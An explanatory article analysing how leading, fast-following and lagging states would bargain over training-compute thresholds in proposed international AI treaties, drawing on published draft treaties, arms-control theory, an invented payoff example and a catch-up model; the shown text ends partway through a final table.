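# How leading and lagging states would bargain over the threshold in an AI treaty

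## What a treaty threshold is and where states stand

A treaty on frontier AI would commit states to ban or supervise the training of the most capable general-purpose AI systems on their territory. Researchers and campaign groups have published drafts since 2023, mainly because they fear that such systems could help people make weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control. Most of the drafts set a numerical limit, the treaty threshold, above which a developer may not train a model at all or may train one only with permission. The states that would have to agree on the threshold differ widely in how advanced their AI developers are. The leading state, meaning one whose developers train models at the frontier, is chiefly the United States in 2026. A fast follower has developers who are months to a few years behind and trying to close the gap; China is the clearest example. Most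 other countries are far behind and have no near-term prospect of training a frontier model. Raising or lowering the threshold would change what each of these groups gives up.

Governments, including those of the United States and China, do not appear to be negotiating a limit on training compute. Every treaty threshold below therefore comes from researchers and campaigners, and any claim about how a state would respond to it is inference.

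### What the number counts

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic a developer uses to train a model, which involves feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its internal parameters. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one basic calculation on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed.

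In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer a limit based on capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it exists. A developer can, however, estimate a run's compute in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and an inspector can check the total afterwards.

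Timing matters for a treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which would take much more invasive inspection.

Testing finished models is the obvious alternative to a compute threshold. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) reject tests as the main trigger because tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to look for. They would still use tests to lower the threshold when a model matches the performance of earlier models with less compute.

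The threshold would have to come down often. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer training with 10^24 FLOP two years from now would get the capability that takes about 9×10^24 FLOP today. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute about sevenfold by itself. This is why Scher and colleagues pair their threshold with restrictions on research into better algorithms, and why Pistillo and colleagues want governments to treat a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny rather than as an end in itself.

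Two treaties with the same numerical threshold could also set different limits if they count compute differently. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, counts all the compute that went into a model, including data preparation. For a distilled model (a small model that learns from the outputs of a larger one), he includes the compute that went into the larger one. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that adjusts a model's own parameters, which on its face excludes the larger model's compute. A fast follower that relied on distilling a rival's models would much prefer Scher and colleagues' definition, and might accept a less favorable threshold to get it.

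### Prohibition and licensing thresholds

A prohibition threshold is a level above which nobody may train a model. Above a licensing threshold, a developer needs approval or must accept monitoring. Compute works better as a measure for licensing, because a harmless model that exceeds the threshold is only delayed while somebody checks it. Under a prohibition, the same model is never built, so no later check can correct the error. Those who propose a ban accept such errors because they think letting a dangerous model through is far worse.

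Licensing can mean anything from registering a training run to needing a foreign government's approval for it. In Aguirre's scheme, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP report and register their training runs with a national agency. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must hand over all its training code, give supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, either of whom may refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can demand copies of the model and order the run stopped partway through.

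States would have reason to value prohibition and licensing thresholds differently, though none has been publicly asked to compare them. A prohibition threshold does not constrain a state whose developers never planned to cross it. A licensing threshold burdens everyone who crosses it, and how much depends on who issues the licence. Under the Scher draft, the United States and China would each show the other's inspectors how its developers train mid-sized models, and the drafters list leaks of sensitive information among the plan's downsides. A third country trying to catch up with the United States and China would need permission from both.

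### The numbers in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four set compute thresholds. Three of the four are the drafts already described, though the comparison does not quite match the wording of two of them. The fourth is *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, and its figures below are as Koopmanschap and Barten report them.

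| Proposal | Prohibition threshold (FLOP) | Licensing threshold or lighter duty (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for further training of models that predate the treaty | 10^22, approval and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 according to Koopmanschap and Barten; the proposal's own discussion of thresholds does not adopt it | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25, licence |
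| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25, reporting and registration; licences depend on capability |

Al Ramiah and colleagues want a halt above some level of compute. But when they discuss that level, they mention 10^25 as a figure that other regulatory proposals often cite, and they say crossing it would bring "higher scrutiny", which is closer to licensing than to a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten also count Aguirre's 10^25 as part of a licensing regime. In Aguirre's text, crossing that number triggers reporting, while licences depend on how autonomous, general and capable a system is. These drafts give little support for citing 10^25 as a proposed worldwide ban.

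Earlier proposals covered a wider range of thresholds. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), Miotti and Wasil suggested 10^21, Trager and colleagues 10^24 and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. Bilge proposed that only a joint international laboratory should train models above 10^23, and that nobody should go above 2.5×10^25. Scholefield and colleagues observe that treaty proposals mostly set lower thresholds than domestic rules, such as the 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. That was fair for the drafts they reviewed, but a ban at 10^27 is an exception. Miotti co-wrote both the proposal that starts at 10^21 and the one whose lower threshold is 10^25, ten thousand times higher.

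The highest figure is a million times the lowest, which suggests that nobody has derived these numbers from a measurement of danger. Scher and colleagues call theirs a best guess. They set it slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models of August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms, so the leading state would have to accept a limit lower than the compute it has already used. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as precedent for a limit lower than what already exists. Aguirre set his cap above any system trained at the time he wrote, with the option of adjusting it later, so the leading state would give up only future runs.

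Who can change the threshold later matters almost as much as the number itself. In the Scher draft, the head of the technical body may change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. Either can therefore let a revision lapse by withholding approval, which gives both a strong reason to fight over the first number.

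### Where the states stand

Public estimates of training compute are best for models whose developers publish details. Scher and colleagues estimate about 3×10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, 4×10^24 for its compatriot DeepSeek-R1, and 5×10^24 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. All three would exceed their prohibition threshold. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

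There appears to be no public compute estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. Aguirre said in 2025 that 10^27 was more than anyone had used, but outsiders cannot establish whether this is still true. A Chinese negotiator looking at a proposed cap of 10^27 might therefore not know whether American developers had already passed it.

Some arithmetic shows what each line means in hardware. Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers use as a yardstick, is rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed:

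- 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week;
- 1,000 chips reach 10^24 in about twelve days;
- 10,000 chips reach 10^25 in the same time;
- 100,000 chips reach 10^27 in about four months.

Real runs would take perhaps twice as long, because chips rarely work at full speed. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips would cost about $31 million for a 10^24 run and about $3 billion for a 10^27 run.

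The best available count of frontier AI chips comes from the research group Epoch AI, as cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million, about 5.5% of the total, to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners, so the Chinese figure could be too low. Because the count sorts most chips by company, it gives no American share to compare with China's.

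Even so, 1.12 million chips is about eleven times the 100,000 in the last line of the arithmetic. If the Chinese chips are anywhere near as fast as an H100, which the reported count does not establish, China has enough hardware on paper for a run at 10^27. But the chips are spread among many owners who use them for other things, and linking 100,000 of them into one run is a hard engineering problem. Still, the shortage probably limits how many such runs China could do alongside everything else more than whether it could do one.

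The lag in capability looks smaller than the gap in chips. Scher and colleagues, relying on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, they thought the next closest country would need a couple of years. These estimates are rough and about a year old, and they measure the distance to the frontier as it stood then. They still support treating China as a fast follower, in a different class from the other lagging states.

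Other states may not be able to detect the smaller runs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plant. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. If they are roughly right, a ban at 10^24 would cover runs that could take place in buildings that satellites can't identify as data centres. To address this, Scher and colleagues would require states to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100s and move it into a monitored facility.

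That requirement would also affect states far behind the frontier. They would lose nothing in the near term from a ban at 10^27, and most governments could afford the $31 million in chips for a 10^24 run, if they could obtain the chips and hire people who know how to use them. But a university with half a million dollars of hardware could reach a licensing threshold of 10^22 in a week, and would then need American and Chinese approval to continue.

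## Why each state prefers a limit just above its own plans

Lowering a prohibition threshold affects a state in four ways. If the drafters are right about the danger, the world gets safer, which benefits every state whether or not it gives anything up. The state may lose training runs that its developers had planned. It may gain or lose ground against a rival. It also has to let foreign inspectors see more, because smaller runs are easier to hide.

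No government has said publicly how it would weigh these against one another. The closest evidence comes from domestic regulation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that lawmakers in the United States and China both appear to have retreated from stricter proposals for regulating large-scale AI, because each government wants to avoid falling behind the other. Technology lobbyists in Washington argued that strict safety rules would hand the American lead to China. Position against a rival clearly matters, but each of those proposals would have bound only one country, and Baker and colleagues think states might be more willing to hold back if they could check that others were doing the same.

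### Three states and one limit

The following example and its numbers are invented. State A plans a training run of 10^27 FLOP, state B one of 10^26 and state C one of 10^24. A and B are rivals, but C is too far behind to rival either.

A state's cut is the number of orders of magnitude it gives up under a limit. At a limit of 10^25, A's cut is two, B's is one and C's is zero. Each state's payoff is:

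payoff = r × (cut to the world's largest run) − own cut − k × (own cut − rival's cut)

The number r is how much a state values taking one order of magnitude off the largest run anywhere, relative to how much it minds losing one order of magnitude itself. The number k is how much it minds losing more orders of magnitude than its rival, and is zero for C. Each state's outside option, which is what it expects if the talks fail, is zero.

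With r = 0.8 for everyone and k = 0.3 for A and B, the payoffs are:

| Limit (FLOP) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^26 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 10^25 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 10^24 | −0.9 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 10^23 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Each state does best when the limit is set at its own plan. At 10^26, A gains 0.8 from the reduced danger but loses 1 by giving up its own run and another 0.3 because B gave up nothing. B gains the same 0.8, plus 0.3 because A fell back. B and C would still prefer any limit in the table to no treaty. A would refuse every limit that binds it, so A decides whether there is a treaty, and B and C can only try to persuade it.

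If r rises to 1.4, so that everyone takes the danger more seriously, A's payoffs at 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and A accepts a binding limit. The first step down, to 10^26, is the hardest because A gives up an order of magnitude while B gives up none, so A gains only if r is greater than 1 + k. Below 10^26, B cuts too. The gap between their cuts stays at one order of magnitude, so k no longer matters, and A gains from each further step if r is greater than 1.

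So when r lies between the two values, A would reject the milder limit but sign the stricter one. At r = 1.2, for example, a limit of 10^26 gives A −0.1 and a limit of 10^25 gives it 0.1. A mediator who proposed a compromise between no limit and 10^25 would therefore lose the leading state's support.

The example simplifies by treating every order of magnitude as equally dangerous and equally valuable. It also compares the states at a single moment, so showing whether a limit would shrink A's lead over time would need a separate model.

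Most of the disagreement is about r and k. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, which implies a very high r. A government that regards AI mainly as an industry would have an r close to zero, so it would never want a limit that constrains it. On k, political scientists have argued for decades about how much the fear of a rival's larger gain hinders cooperation. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 2013), Grieco defends the realist view that it often does. Snidal and Powell had built models in which its effect depends on circumstances, and Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist case and that Powell's model omits some sources of the fear. Their debate does not give a value of k for the United States and China.

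### Why states ask for a margin

A state that knew its plans exactly could propose a limit equal to them, but few would take that risk. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty can take years, so a delegation has to consider the training runs its developers will want when the treaty takes effect. It also has to allow for error, since a run planned at half the limit could exceed it if inspectors also count the compute used to prepare data.

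Leaders would also face pressure from the agencies and companies whose programmes the limit would cut. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes how leaders handle the same pressure in trade. They expect that an industry will sometimes demand protection so strongly that giving in is in their interest, so they agree to penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they must. A margin above planned runs would similarly let a leader give in to an AI laboratory or a defence ministry, but without breaking the treaty.

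A, the leading state in the example, gets zero with a limit of 10^27, a limit of 10^28 or no treaty. It still has a reason to keep the limit fairly close to its own plans. If B unexpectedly planned a run of 10^28, a limit of 10^27 would bind only B, and A would gain 1.1.

A margin above its own plans has a downside for B, because the looser limit also applies to A. Suppose r is 0.8 again and B may later want a run of 10^27. A limit of 10^26 gives B a payoff of 1.1 if its plans stay the same and −0.2 if they grow, while a limit of 10^27 gives it zero either way. B therefore prefers the looser limit only if it is more than about 85% sure that it will want the larger run.

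That changes if agencies have a strong voice in the delegation. If B gives each lost order of magnitude three times the weight, the −0.2 becomes −2.2, and B prefers the looser limit once the chance of wanting the larger run exceeds one in three. So a fast follower might ask for less room than the leader, unless the people who run its AI programme also write its negotiating position.

### Do states obey only easy treaties?

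If the three states sign at 10^27 and all comply, nobody learns whether A would obey a limit of 10^25. An observer might still conclude that compute treaties work.

Downs and colleagues made this objection to an influential body of research. The study of compliance had been marginal since the Second World War, according to Simmons's *Compliance with International Agreements* (1998), but it was reviving in the 1990s. Several scholars in the field reported that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Abram and Antonia Chayes traced most violations to ambiguous wording, weak administrative capacity and economic or social changes beyond a government's control. They proposed managing these problems through consultation, technical help and openness.

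Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high, but they think it shows little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare the researchers to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals waste money, missing that the under-rehearsed orchestras have switched to easier pieces. To compare treaties fairly, a researcher would have to allow for depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

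They then show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, using a model of two countries that each charge a 100% tariff and could agree to cut it. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Only the threat that the other country will suspend the deal deters cheating. Sustaining a 5% cut requires a threatened suspension of two periods, and even a threat to end cooperation forever can sustain a cut of at most about 37%. Those figures depend on the payoffs they assumed and don't apply to AI, but deeper cooperation would also need stronger enforcement in any treaty where each side would like to cheat while the other complies.

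Their historical evidence is mixed but mostly fits their argument. They count the SALT ceilings on nuclear launchers as shallow. They also count the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals as shallow, since most of the reductions came before states ratified it. In trade policy, depth and enforcement grew together. Under the old trade regime, a country accused of breaking the rules could veto the ruling against it, and members used sanctions only once. When members agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings stand unless every member rejects them.

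Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for scrapping existing weapons, but its record is a problem for anyone proposing a low compute limit. Downs and colleagues report that arms control scholars regard it as both the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, and individual Japanese and Italian cruisers were a fifth larger than announced.

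The most obvious good reply is that some deep treaties have held without much provision for enforcement. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and the START agreement cut strategic warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues answer that these cuts look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was collapsing. That answer is reasonable for START, which was signed in the Soviet Union's last months, but weaker for the INF Treaty, which was signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. They also admit that their measure of depth is crude, since nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty.

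Another reply is that punishment can do too much harm. Ronald Mitchell, one of the scholars they criticise, argued that a state retaliating by breaking the treaty also hurts the states that complied. The problem would be worse with AI, because if A punished B's cheating by going back to 10^27 runs, it would restore the danger that led it to sign. That threat is hard to believe from a state with a high r, so a deep compute treaty would need some other penalty, such as sanctions or a cut in chip supplies.

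Shallow treaties can also be useful. Downs and colleagues say there is nothing wrong with them in themselves, and grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A limit set at A's current plan requires no change from A when it signs. If A's plans later grow tenfold and the limit stays the same, the treaty becomes a deep one. The high compliance figures cannot show whether it would then survive.

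American sceptics of arms control go further, with the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence-policy institute, arguing in a paper that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It also argues that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. On that view, even a shallow treaty puts the side that complies at a disadvantage. The INF Treaty seems to count against the first claim, because the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles. But the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating the treaty, which is the kind of history the sceptics have in mind.

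### Why a lower limit needs closer inspection

Downs and colleagues focus mainly on punishment. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) treats inspection as the main obstacle to a deal. Its model has one state that might secretly arm and another that wants to be sure it has not. A deal is possible only if two conditions hold. Inspectors must see enough that cheating would probably be caught and so would not be worthwhile. They must also not see so much that their own government would do better to exploit what they learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces. If deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely grant, there is no deal, even when both sides would be better off with one.

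In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed only whether the inspected state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. In the tariff model, even the harshest threat can deter only so much cheating. The results probably differ because a country in the tariff model can cheat for a full period before anyone responds. Coe and Vaynman assume short periods and inspection that can be made as thorough as necessary, so the response comes almost at once.

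The idea has been tested on three arms races, including the one between the United States and Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. The United States wanted assurance that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. Access thorough enough to convince Washington would also have helped it remove the regime, so Iraq refused. Washington took the refusal as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

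Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but failed to limit armies or aircraft. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to military production, and only inspectors on the ground could have checked whether they had. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have shown how far its war stocks had run down.

The INF Treaty shows how reluctance to accept inspections can ease. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators later settled on narrower access, and American engineers devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet political leaders also changed their minds about the risk after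 deciding that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that the level of a limit affects how much inspection it needs. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because one hidden weapon matters less to a state that already faces a hundred than to one that faces none. The same reasoning applies to compute. If everyone stops at 10^24 operations, a cheat who secretly repeats a 10^26 training run gets a hundred times the permitted compute, using methods that developers already know.

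Their theory also implies that inspectors must look harder for anything small, quick to make, spread over many sites or similar to civilian activity. AI training has most of these features, and each tenfold cut in the threshold means a cheat has to hide only a tenth as many chips. The chip counts in this table assume H100s running at full speed for about four months. The site descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

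| Limit (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 100,000 | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | Mostly detectable by satellite unless the state hides it |
| 10^25 | 1,000 | Cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10^24 | 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside |

Koopmanschap and Barten take their satellite figure from a classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all of the few smaller ones in its sample. Electricity records would not narrow the search much. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and many factories also draw steady power all day.

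A state that tried to hide its chips would do better still. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could confidently rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They note that perhaps a million chips worldwide have not been traced to an owner, which puts a rough upper limit on how many could be hidden.

That finding concerns only part of the work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) separate locating AI chips from checking that known chips are not doing a large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten think the checking would still work fairly well at low thresholds, because inspectors monitor each known chip, though it costs more as more actors become able to break the rules. They also think governments could track new chips, since so few companies make the most advanced ones. If so, the search for hidden chips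 would mostly happen once, when the treaty began. They did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may be the hardest part.

Scher and colleagues would gather the chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. Monitoring all large clusters resembles an option that Coe and Vaynman mention for the interwar years, when the powers could in principle have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell military ones from civilian ones. But a ban would have eliminated too many valuable civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Civilian uses make up most of the market for AI chips.

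Baker and colleagues consider only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, so that smaller activity can go on undisturbed. Two thousand H100s running at full speed for three months do about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, so the paper's methods suit a threshold of around 10^25 or more much better than a ban at 10^24.

It is unclear whether the United States or China would object more to inspection. Coe and Vaynman expect secretive governments to resist it, because inspectors might learn about much more than the weapon in question, and they found that the Soviet Union resisted more than the United States. By that reasoning, China would object more. But the secrets most exposed by inspecting frontier AI chips are model weights and training methods, and the leading state has more of those to lose. An American company might accept Chinese inspectors at its data centre only if they could learn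 almost nothing except how much training took place there.

Devices that do this are the AI equivalent of the INF sensor. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips that would log what the chips had done, taps that would record data passing between them, and power meters that would check declared use against consumption. Most of the strongest versions do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until engineers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start with little preparation. A neutral inspectorate could also do the job, but each side would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it, and Iraq had good reason to doubt this of its inspectors.

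Politics at home can also change what a state will accept. According to the New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

In the invented example with r = 1.4, A gets 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 at 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24, and another 0.4 for every further step down. Suppose inspection costs A nothing extra at 10^26, 0.2 at 10^25, 0.8 at 10^24, and steeply more at each step below that. A's payoffs become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so it now prefers 10^25, as does B if it faces the same costs. If better monitoring devices cut the cost at 10^24 to 0.3, both would prefer 10^24, even though neither had become more worried about AI.

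## Whether a limit would preserve the leader's advantage

A state deciding whether to sign has to consider which training runs it would lose at once and where the limit would leave it some years later. A follower has reason to fear that a freeze would lock in the leader's advantage, while the leader has reason to fear that it would give rivals time to catch up. American critics of a halt already make the second argument. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Even Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would bind both the United States and China, concede that it would give up the American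 technological lead.

Either fear could be right, depending on what the treaty freezes.

### What a treaty would freeze

A uniform prohibition threshold limits only new training runs. Each state keeps its chips, its know-how and, unless the treaty also restricts them, its existing models.

How much a limit on training compute narrows the leader's advantage depends on where it is set. Suppose the leader has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and the follower with 10^26. A limit of 10^27 would let the follower's training runs grow tenfold while the leader's could not grow. A limit of 10^25 would bar both from training at their current scale, but if existing models could stay in use, the leader would keep one trained at a scale the follower was no longer allowed to reach.

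The leader would also keep more chips for running its models. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. By these figures, Microsoft spent about four and a half times as much per year, and a ban on new training runs would leave that gap in place. Know-how might matter more under a limit, because if nobody may train with more than 10^25 FLOP, a developer can still get ahead by using the permitted compute better. This favours whichever state has the better algorithms, until they leak.

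Whether a licensing threshold favours the leader depends partly on who can afford to meet its conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $10 million per run, whatever its size. At 2025 prices that is about a third of the cost of 1,000 H100s, which could do a 10^24 run in twelve days. It is about 0.3% of the cost of 100,000 H100s, which could do a 10^27 run in four months. A cost that doesn't grow with the run falls hardest on small developers, and so on countries where most developers are small.

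Licensing conditions can also favour the leader by design. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's AI regulation. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs through a joint project. A follower outside that alliance could at best import chips, while the leader's project trained frontier models.

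Rules about how developers divide up their compute also preserve the leader's advantage, though less obviously. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, suggests that American companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. The paper concentrates on domestic rules, but the group expects international ones to be broadly similar. If both countries followed the same percentages, the one with ten times the chips would still have ten times the compute for capability research.

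A pause on capability would stop both states from building more capable models by any method, so the visible gap between them would stay the same. But unless the treaty also stopped them from buying chips, each would become able to advance faster if it resumed development or cheated.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a pause of this kind is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends. Its scenario assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and companies in several countries develop AI slowly under joint supervision. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

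Under Plan A, each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train only in audited clusters. The two governments would also jointly control new chips and move existing ones into audited facilities, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario. Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction, and Rodriguez and Cox report in their summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo that its authors put its chances at only 5–20%.

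Plan A would deliberately weaken one part of the American advantage by making all AI research public, which would give away American algorithms. Publication would make cheating easier to notice and give companies less reason to work on capabilities that their competitors could copy. The AI Futures Project finds this easier to justify as part of an international deal than as something the United States does alone, and adds that how much the United States would lose depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the algorithms anyway.

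The AI Futures Project also worries about chips that pile up unused during a long pause, which it calls "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, these chips could let both countries race faster than they could have before it. Plan A would therefore use tradable permits to limit compute growth to one doubling a year, according to Rodriguez and Cox. It also includes a deterrent called mutually assured compute destruction.

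Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation, but not why it should keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. An economic model by Li Gan of Texas A&M University makes part of this objection measurable.

### How fast a follower could catch up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, places AI capability on a scale that starts with a model able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's capability grows in two ways:

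follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better models to help with the work. The follower also advances through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader, for instance by distilling the leader's models or using its published algorithms. In Gan's main example the diffusion rate δ is 0.106, so diffusion closes about 11% of the gap each month. Diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

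A follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. It gains quickly at first by copying the leader, but this diffusion slows as the gap closes and less remains to copy, so the follower relies more on its own slower research. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the fraction of the remaining gap that diffusion closes per unit of time and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. If u is 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead.

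The 12 months is an input that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan calculated that for both estimates to be true, 81% of the follower's initial progress must depend on diffusion. Nobody has measured that share for China. In the simplified version, the calculated share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

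Without any diffusion, a follower that had been keeping pace would catch up in six months. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need the same time if the United States paused alone. So the main difference between the two forecasts could be how much they assume Chinese progress depends on American work. If the follower also had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

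Under Gan's assumptions, a leader that slowed down without stopping could stay ahead with little of its compute. The follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed, and quadrupling research compute doubles that speed. The leader could match the follower's pace with less than 1% of its compute. But its lead would shrink until it had almost no time to respond to a surprise.

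### How long a mutual pause could last

In Gan's mutual pause, both countries stop improving their models and continue safety research. The capability gap stays constant, but compute doubles every six months, so a follower that started cheating later would need less time to catch up. It would need 12 months if it cheated from the start of the pause, 8.6 if it started after a year, and 5.7 if it started after two.

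Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to comply. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, before monitoring costs, and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without a response from its rival gets 3.2, and one that waits while the other cheats gets 0.6. The monitoring rate is the number of discoveries inspectors would make per month if someone were cheating, and monitoring costs each country 27 times that rate.

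An agreement requires enough monitoring to deter cheating. At the start of the pause this takes a rate of 0.032, which gives a 32% chance of catching a country that cheats within 12 months. A country that is caught ends up in a race worth 1.0, and one that is not caught gets 3.2, so cheating yields 2.5 on average, the same as complying. Monitoring must also cost less than the 1.5 that each country gains from avoiding the race, so neither will accept a rate above 0.056.

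As the catch-up time falls, the required rate rises:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Payoff from complying, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last column falls below 1.0, the payoff from racing, at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would prefer racing to a monitored limit. Even before then, racing is a stable outcome if each country expects the other to race.

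The date is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month at which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
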